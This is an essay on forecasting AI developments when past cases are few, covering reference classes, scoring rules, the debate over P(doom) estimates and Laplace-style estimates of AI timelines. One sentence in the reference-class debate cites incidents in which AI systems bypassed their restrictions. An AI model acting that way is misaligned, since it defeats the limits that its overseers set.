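# Forecasting AI developments when there are few or no past cases

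## Base rates, forecasts and how they are scored

Forecasting AI developments means predicting whether, or by when, AI systems will reach some ability or have some effect on the world. Forecasters usually give a probability or a range of dates so that others can later check the forecast against what happened. Many of the field's tools come from areas with long records, such as weather forecasting, where forecasters can start by counting how often an event has happened before. Many questions about AI concern events that have happened once, never, or only under conditions that have since changed, so counting past cases gives little guidance.

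In 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament were asked when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best pre-university mathematicians. No AI had come close, and even in 2023 no system could earn a single point, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, shows that forecasters thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

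One miss does not prove that the forecasters reasoned badly, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Telling a bad forecast from an unlucky one takes many forecasts, a rule for scoring them, and some idea of what a sensible starting estimate would have been.

### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters usually get their starting number from a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the event. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class. For example, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026), the larger US airlines and their partners scheduled 7,736,770 domestic flights in 2025, and 76.42% of them arrived on time, meaning less than 15 minutes late. A traveller who knows only that her next flight is domestic can put its chance of being on time at about 76%. If she knows the airline, she can do better,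 since the rate ranged from 70.68% for Frontier to 81.95% for Hawaiian. The rate varied about as much by month, with 69.2% in July and 83.1% in September. Even Hawaiian, the smallest of these classes, had about 80,000 flights, so she can narrow the class and still have many cases.

Psychologists call forecasting from similar past cases the outside view. The inside view starts from details of the case itself, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the distinction, which he drew with Amos Tversky, to a textbook project in the 1970s. His team had worked for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess had been about the same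 as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

Kahneman concedes that so close a match was luck. He argues more generally that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, gives a roughly correct starting estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust up or down for the details of the case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters can look up those statistics only if somebody has them. Fox could supply them because he knew of quite a few other teams.

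### How a reference class can fail

Some events have no past cases. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives the examples of AI permanently disempowering humanity and an AI system causing a catastrophe that kills more than 5% of the population. A forecaster could count every year since the first computers as a trial in which no disaster occurred, but in most of those years no system could have caused one. Sempere adds that such questions resolve only when it is too late, so nobody can learn from the score.

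Other reference classes contain only one or two cases. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, only one AI entry had ever reached medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, recall that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in 2024 and scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. Counted as attempts at gold, 2023 and 2024 give a base rate of zero out of two. That base rate leaves out the improvement from no points in 2023 to one point short of gold in 2024, which is rather good evidence that gold was close.

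A reference class with enough cases can still mislead if those cases come from conditions that no longer hold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. This slow progress led many people to expect that meaningful gains would take years more, and the paper lists the episode among recent surprises. AI systems' methods at the Olympiad also changed quickly. In 2024 human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for DeepMind's systems, which then computed for two to three days. A year later a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. Flight punctuality changes too, but it fell only from 78.10% in 2024 to 76.42% in 2025, so a traveller who used the 2024 figure as a forecast would have been off by less than two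 percentage points.

Finally, forecasters may disagree about which cases belong in a reference class. One who insists on contest conditions has to exclude the AI silver medal at the 2024 Olympiad, because of the translators and the extra days, and is left with no past cases. Forecasters can also disagree when there are many cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of US private-sector business establishments opened in March 2013 were still operating ten years later, but only 29.1% of those in the information industry. Someone judging the prospects of a new AI company could defend using either figure. Forecasters also define "human-level AI" differently. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knows of at least five definitions.

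### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong on its own, so forecasters grade it with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

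Forecasters could have been asked two questions about the 2025 Olympiad: whether DeepMind's system would reach gold, and whether it would earn all 42 points. It earned 35, enough for gold, so the first outcome counts as 1 and the second as 0. Three invented forecasters would have scored as follows.

| Stated chance of gold, of full marks | Score on gold | Score on full marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
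| 60%, 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 30%, 10% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2%, 0% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The forecaster who said 30% and 10% did no better than someone who answers 50% to every question and so always scores 0.25. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, notes that a forecaster who knows every outcome scores 0, and one who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

The squared gap has a useful property. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

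*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster has no control over *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The rest of the expected score comes from error in the forecast, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call any rule with this property proper.

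Three other measures come up often.

- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a forecaster gave about 30%, some 30% should occur.
- The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, and a forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.
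- The continuous ranked probability score handles questions whose answer is a quantity, such as a price or a date. It averages the Brier scores of all the questions of the form "will the answer be at most *x*?"

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everybody else. This forecast is clearly more useful, but its calibration is much worse, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than the predicted 10%. The informed forecaster has only a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

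The gap is tiny because *q*(1 − *q*) is small when *q* is small, so being right can improve the score only slightly. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half of them coin flips and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. That is worse than the average of about 0.10 for someone who can't tell which rare events will happen but lowers their score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. Brier scores from sets of questions with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and an average over a mixed set mostly measures skill on the evenly balanced questions.

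### Rare events and short records

Many of the AI questions that worry people most concern rare events, where worse forecasters can have better track records for decades. Sempere gives the example of a world where a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of striking each year. It takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, people who forecast 0% have a better record than people who correctly forecast 2%.

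If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years in a row without it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Whenever that happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores better than one who always says 2%.

| Ten-year record | Share of records | Brier score, always 0% | Brier score, always 2% | Log score, always 0% | Log score, always 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 82% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.02 |
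| One event | 17% | 0.1000 | 0.0964 | infinite | 0.41 |

The remaining 1% to 2% of records contain two or more events. The record has to run for 35 years before the forecaster who says 2% has a better than even chance of being ahead. Something similar happened in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. The institute attributed the rule's success partly to the many questions about low-probability events that did not occur.

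The table is also relevant to an old complaint about the Brier score. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event with a 10% chance and compares a forecaster who always says 0% with one who always says 25%. The squared errors relative to the true 10% are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who says 0% gets the better Brier score on average. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because 0% is a very strong claim about something that happens one time in ten. He would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which amounts to the log score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, similarly defends the log score's infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, on the grounds that a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't keep betting.

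Paleka and colleagues show that when some questions are resolved incorrectly, as happens on real platforms, forecasters can improve their log score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even where those are correct. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for. For forecasts of catastrophes, the log score seems better, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, and such a forecast gives no one a reason to prepare.

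No scoring rule makes up for missing data. If one forecaster puts the chance of an event at 2% a year and another puts it at 0.2%, ten years without the event have a probability of 82% under the first forecast and 98% under the second. Such a decade favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind, although the two forecasts differ tenfold and could justify very different precautions.

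*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any outcomes, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the rival forecasts. Its simulations of events with a probability of one in a thousand use between 2,000 and 20,000 separate cells in which an earthquake may or may not occur. Distinguishing forecasts of similar quality takes a lot of data even when the events are common. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, estimates that reliably detecting a small advantage over the market's forecast takes roughly 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. Questions about AI come in far smaller numbers, and they are not independent, because one surprise in the general pace of progress can shift the outcomes of many of them in the same direction.

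### Four methods

Forecasters who have neither a good reference class nor a long record showing whom to trust rely on four methods. In estimation from sparse counts, they calculate a base rate using a rule that gives a probability above zero even when there are few or no past events. In trend extrapolation, they extend the past course of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, to the level at which the event would occur. In structured expert judgment, a group of experts give probabilities under fixed rules for asking questions, giving feedback and combining answers. In narrative reasoning, forecasters describe the chain of causes that would lead to the event and judge how likely each step is.

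## Choosing a reference class, and the case against giving a number

Before forecasters can count past cases, they have to decide which cases are similar enough to count. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying that choice the reference class problem. To illustrate it, the English logician John Venn supposed in *The Logic of Chance* that nine out of ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are harmed by it, and that nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) who live there benefit. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, a doctor who counts Englishmen will tell him to stay at home, and one who counts people with consumption will tell him to go, although both statistics are correct.

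In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if there were reliable statistics on them. But as a class narrows, it soon runs out of cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can take account of everything they know about a person, because a class that specific has too few members to yield a statistic.

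*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by David Manheim, gives the example of forecasting how long Kim Jong-un will live. Manheim is a superforecaster, a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, but a brother died at 46. The reference class could instead be dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme and that rebels later killed him. Kim is the only member of the last class.

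Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that an event has no single true probability, because probability is always relative to some description. John Smith can have one probability of benefiting as an Englishman and another as a consumptive without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which description to use when someone has to act. He adds that people who treat probability as a personal degree of belief can avoid the problem only by giving up any account of why such a belief should guide anyone's actions.

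Some writers are less troubled by the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the problem is real, on the view that people construct probabilities in the first place. *On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, finds no unambiguous solution but notes that people can often make and defend a reasonable practical choice. An airline passenger can do that easily because the sensible classes have fairly similar on-time rates. For human-level AI, the rates differ much more between sensible classes.

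### Three classes for human-level AI

Human-level AI here means a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. It can be classified as a technology that changes all work. A strict count finds two such changes, farming and the industrial revolution, in about 10,000 years. That is 0.02% a year, or a 0.4% chance of another in the next twenty years. Someone who instead counts steam power, electricity, the car, the computer and the internet gets five in about 250 years, which is 2% a year, or a 33% chance in twenty years. Both forecasters accept the same history, but their answers differ about eightyfold because they set different thresholds for how large a change must be. Neither figure is specific to AI, since the next such technology could be something else.

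Human-level AI is also a goal that a research field has pursued since the 1950s. Other fields have achieved ambitious goals such as powered flight and reading the human genome, but not commercial fusion power or a general cure for cancer, despite many decades of work. This class suggests that success within a few decades is a serious possibility. A more exact estimate is difficult because nobody keeps a full list of such goals, and people tend to forget the ones that failed. The researcher Tom Davidson used a class of this kind as one of four in his estimate of AI timelines.

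A third option is to treat human-level AI as the arrival of a more capable species. The obvious case is the spread of modern humans, after which the Neanderthals and many large animals died out. This class gives no date for human-level AI and bears only on what happens afterwards, suggesting that the less capable species does badly. AI also differs from these cases in an important way, because developers try to make their systems serve people, whereas nobody designed humans to serve other species.

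Kahneman advises forecasters to choose several reference classes and look at the statistics of each. He credits this advice, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), to Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on the method at Oxford. If the classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think harder.

### Reference class tennis

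Because no rule determines which reference class to use, people can pick one that yields the answer they already believe. On internet forums about AI risk, sceptics have grouped superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world, all of which, they said, had failed. Their opponents replied that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, or grouped AI with things that experts had wrongly declared impossible, such as flying machines. Participants came to call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

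Manheim guesses that the economist Robin Hanson might class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment. He guesses that Hanson's opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, might instead choose a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer belongs in the class Manheim attributes to Hanson.

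A more recent dispute is whether AI is a "normal" technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn calculations about what AI cannot do. If that happens, the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide, because none of them did research on its own successors. The disagreement is about what drives progress, so counting more inventions will not resolve it.

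In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) blames some of the confusion on vocabulary. He lists things other than reference class forecasting that he has heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and the mere feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines is on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. He objects because experiments support reference class forecasting, and people treat that evidence as support for methods the experiments never tested.

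He therefore proposes that forecasters stop using both terms and say exactly what they did, even if it was a wild guess. He also accepts Yudkowsky's point that a comparison with a few loosely similar cases is an analogy, not reference class forecasting. By that standard, most of the comparisons for human-level AI above are analogies. Some commenters thought the ban unnecessary, since speakers usually make clear which outside view they mean, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Either change would help, because anyone who claims to have used a reference class should be asked which one and why, and "the outside view" tends to hide that question.

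### The case against a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that for some events no reference class is good enough. They object to governments using a figure such as a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades to justify costly restrictions, for example on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as academic work or as help for private decisions.

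They start from the political principle that a state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, so whoever supplies the probability must be able to convince a sceptic. They see three ways to do this: citing past cases, deriving the number from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale according to how well past cases help predict them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent, but it resembles failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species,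 the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

One reply is that uniqueness comes in degrees. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in a chapter of *The Future of Risk Management*, cite the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and Price notes that risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements.

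Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the difference is one of degree, so the dispute is over how much dissimilarity is too much. The *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and knew that cold made the seals less flexible. The nearest equivalents for AI are incidents in which systems have bypassed their restrictions, and it is far less clear how to estimate the probability of extinction from them. On this premise the critics seem to me closer to the truth than Price, although "no information" is too strong.

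The second route needs a theory. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a very large one occurs. Data from nuclear tests then help to show how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some researchers assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier and doesn't address loss of control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the danger into premises and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives about 5% by 2070, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls his numbers for the premises unstable and subjective, but offers them because he thinks they convey his best guesses and help others to disagree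 productively. That is a good reason to publish them, but they don't amount to a tested theory. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes these dangers seriously, also says that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging helps, since forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

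### Can a track record rescue a guess?

A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still earn trust through a good track record. Dawid suggests that when an assessor estimates the risk that a paroled prisoner will turn violent, we judge that estimate by how the assessor's other forecasts turned out. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem, although the problem remains unsolved for a single case.

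The first of Narayanan and Kapoor's two answers is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If a brilliant forecaster of elections announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year, nobody should believe it. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that shorter-range AI questions can show who understands AI well, and that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss it as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones, though for some of those questions the best available way to judge the outcome is a panel's opinion. A good record on milestones seems to me weak but real evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe, since both require some view of how fast AI will progress.

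Their other answer is mathematical. They compare forecaster F, who always states the true probability, with G, who does the same but never goes below 1% and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster must make an estimated hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better log score, and a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks.

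Those figures apply when F and G answer different questions, so that luck in which events happen outweighs the small gap between them. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either rule. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Cruder exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that outcome had a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, under their own forecast. The main obstacle is therefore a shortage of settled questions about rare AI disasters. The critics' premise still holds in practice, but a large collection of questions about rare events in general could test whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates their chances.

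### Words in place of numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification", because experts' vague fears are turned into numbers that become vague fears again in policymakers' minds. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. But people also misread words. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought this would sound like "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouraging.

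Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount that episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them to match common verbal scales. Phrases such as "we judge" allow two categories, confidence levels (low, moderate and high) allow three, and the US intelligence agencies' scale of terms such as "likely" allows seven. Rounding to any of these scales consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including on longer-range questions, under different scoring rules, and when the forecasts were not extreme.

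This is good evidence that people's numbers can carry more information than their words, but only for the kind of question on which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters can have skill. It does not show that anyone's 3% for extinction is more informative than "unlikely". Even so, the seven-step scale would suit this debate badly, because its lowest step runs from 0% to about 14%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and an AI expert's 12% would get the same label.

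Numbers also make inconsistencies visible. Hickman imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. A sceptic gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million and the attack a chance of 1%. To be consistent, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe after the attack can be at most one in 10,000 (one in a million divided by 1%). A worried forecaster who gave the catastrophe 10% and the attack 80% can go no higher than 12.5%. Hickman mistakenly has the sceptic rise to one in a thousand. Nobody could have caught this mistake if the sceptic had only gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

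### The decision that remains

A government without a probability still has to act or not act. Suppose a policy would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion of damage. The policy pays for itself if the chance *p* satisfies

*p* × ½ × $50 trillion > $100 billion,

which means any *p* above 0.4%. A government that weighs only expected costs and turns the policy down is acting as if the risk is below 0.4%, whether or not anyone says so.

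Narayanan and Kapoor think this arithmetic is dangerous. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so the whole policy depends on an unfounded estimate. Price considers the similar objection that a tiny probability of a vast harm could justify banning anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But this reply assumes that those claims deserve some weight, which the critics dispute.

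The critics' better defence is about the burden of proof. They hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, while those who oppose restrictions need not justify theirs. This principle concerns how governments should treat citizens, and it would stand even if the estimates were too low. Its weakness is that a government that permits a dangerous activity also exposes people who never agreed to the risk. The critics also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That is also a forecast, so Hickman reasonably asks how large the increase would be.

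Sempere agrees with much of the critics' case, and suspects that forecasters' lists of possible AI developments often leave out what will actually happen, as when most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still thinks it would be a mistake to abandon forecasting for something like scenario planning, which could assume even more strongly that the planner knows what the future will look like.

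### A range in place of a point

A third position is to give a range instead of a single value. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calls such statements interval probabilities, a form of what philosophers call imprecise probabilities. For example, someone might say that the chance of extinction from AI this century lies between 0.25% and 12%, without calling any value in that range more likely than another.

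A forecaster with imprecise probabilities reports only the two ends of a range, without weighting the values between them as someone with ordinary uncertainty about a number would. Suppose a forecaster does weight them, and thinks the chance could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The median of those values is 0.1% and their average is about 1.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that scoring rules reward the average, although the median may be closer to what people mean by their belief. Two forecasters with identical doubts could therefore publish numbers that differ about tenfold.

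A range reflects thin evidence better than a single number does, but it often fails to settle a decision. The range from 0.25% to 12% contains the 0.4% threshold, so the $100 billion policy is worthwhile at the upper end and wasteful at the lower end. The decision-maker then needs a further rule. A cautious rule judges each option by its worst result anywhere in the range. Here that favours the policy, and in general it gives great power to whoever sets the upper end. A permissive rule accepts any option that is best for some value in the range, so it allows either adopting or rejecting the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high.

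Ranges can also lead people to pass up guaranteed gains. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone whose probability for a claim runs from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so the permissive rule lets the person refuse both, although taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the bets together, but that means checking every choice against all the others on offer.

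New information can also make a range wider. Suppose I have no idea whether some claim is true, so my range for it is 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true tosses a fair coin out of my sight, and my probability for heads is 50%. The friend then truthfully tells me that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. My range for heads must now match my range for the claim, so my 50% becomes a range of 0% to 100%.

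Finally, ranges are hard to score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a single probability gets the best expected score only by reporting it honestly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no rule that gives a single number as the score can do the same for ranges. A forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" is never wrong, so somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise wide ranges.

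## Estimating a probability from few or no past events

If something has never happened, dividing the number of past events by the number of opportunities gives a probability of zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. The Space Shuttle, for example, flew 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* accident. Forecasters therefore use rules that keep the estimate above zero. The best known comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far.

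### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that every trial in a series has the same chance *p* of success, and that nobody knows *p*. Laplace treated all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains what follows with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball along a table, and the point where it stops stands for *p*. Each later ball is a trial, which succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the first one. After *n* failures there are *n* balls to the right of the first ball and none to its left. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 positions in the row, and only the leftmost counts as a success, so the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2). If *s* of the *n* trials have succeeded, the chance is

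(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

A forecaster who added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and then simply counted, would get the same answer.

To forecast several trials, multiply the chances of failure. After *n* failures the next trial fails with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the one after that with probability (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

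*m*/(1 + *n* + *m*).

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies Laplace's rule to human-level AI, which by his definition must also cost no more than a human doing the same work. It counts 64 years of failure, from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field to 2020. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the rule gives a probability of success of 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or about 20%.

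Davidson thinks this estimate is far too high because the rule starts from an absurdly high probability, which decades of failure have only partly corrected. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed so fast.

The estimate can also depend on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. The estimates differ because both seismologists assume a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first trial, which lasts a decade for one and a year for the other.

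### Forecasting from elapsed time

Sevilla and Erdil solve this by making the trials ever shorter. In the limit, if an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For human-level AI that is 1/(1 + 16/64), or 80%, which again leaves a 20% chance of arrival by 2036. After 64 yearly failures, counting trials in months instead of years barely changes the estimate.

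The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same formula in 1993, based on a different argument. If someone observes something at a random moment in its life, that moment is as likely to fall in the first half as in the second, so there is a 50% chance that the thing will last at least as long as it already has. More generally, it lasts at least another *Y* times its present age with probability 1/(1 + *Y*). Its remaining life therefore has a 95% chance of being between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, recounts how Gott applied this to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, the 95% range was 3.15 to 4,800 more years. For the 64 years without human-level AI, it is 1.6 to about 2,500 more years.

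A similar idea is called Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) states that for things that don't wear out, such as technologies, the expected remaining life is proportional to present age. Under Gott's formula, by contrast, the median remaining life equals the present age, but the average is infinite because a few cases last enormously long.

Caves shows that Gott's argument holds only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age, and who therefore can't use it to predict anything. Anyone who learns the age should start from what they know about how long such things last, and rule out the lifetimes it has already exceeded. Under Gott's formula, a 40-year-old would have a 25% chance of living to 160. Caves accepts the formula only when there is no identifiable time scale.

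In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917, and got about a 10% chance that they would win by 2005. Assuming only that the 30 major-league teams were equally good gives 26%. The team did win in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate is based on the number of teams, a relevant fact that Gott's rule leaves out.

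### Starting from a more sceptical prior

A forecaster who expects human-level AI to be difficult can put that belief into the calculation by changing the imaginary record. Instead of one success and one failure, the forecaster adds *a* successes and *b* failures, which need not be whole numbers. In mathematical terms, this replaces Laplace's equal weighting with a beta prior, a starting distribution in which the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to

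*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1).

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). When *a* is 1, the same cancellation as before gives the chance of success within the next *m* trials as

*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *b* is 1. Setting *b* to 299 makes the chance in the first year 1 in 300 and gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. The chance of human-level AI by 2036 then becomes 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Without any past failures, the chance of success within 16 years would be 5.1%. The 64 years of failure lower the estimate by less than one percentage point because this prior already made early success unlikely.

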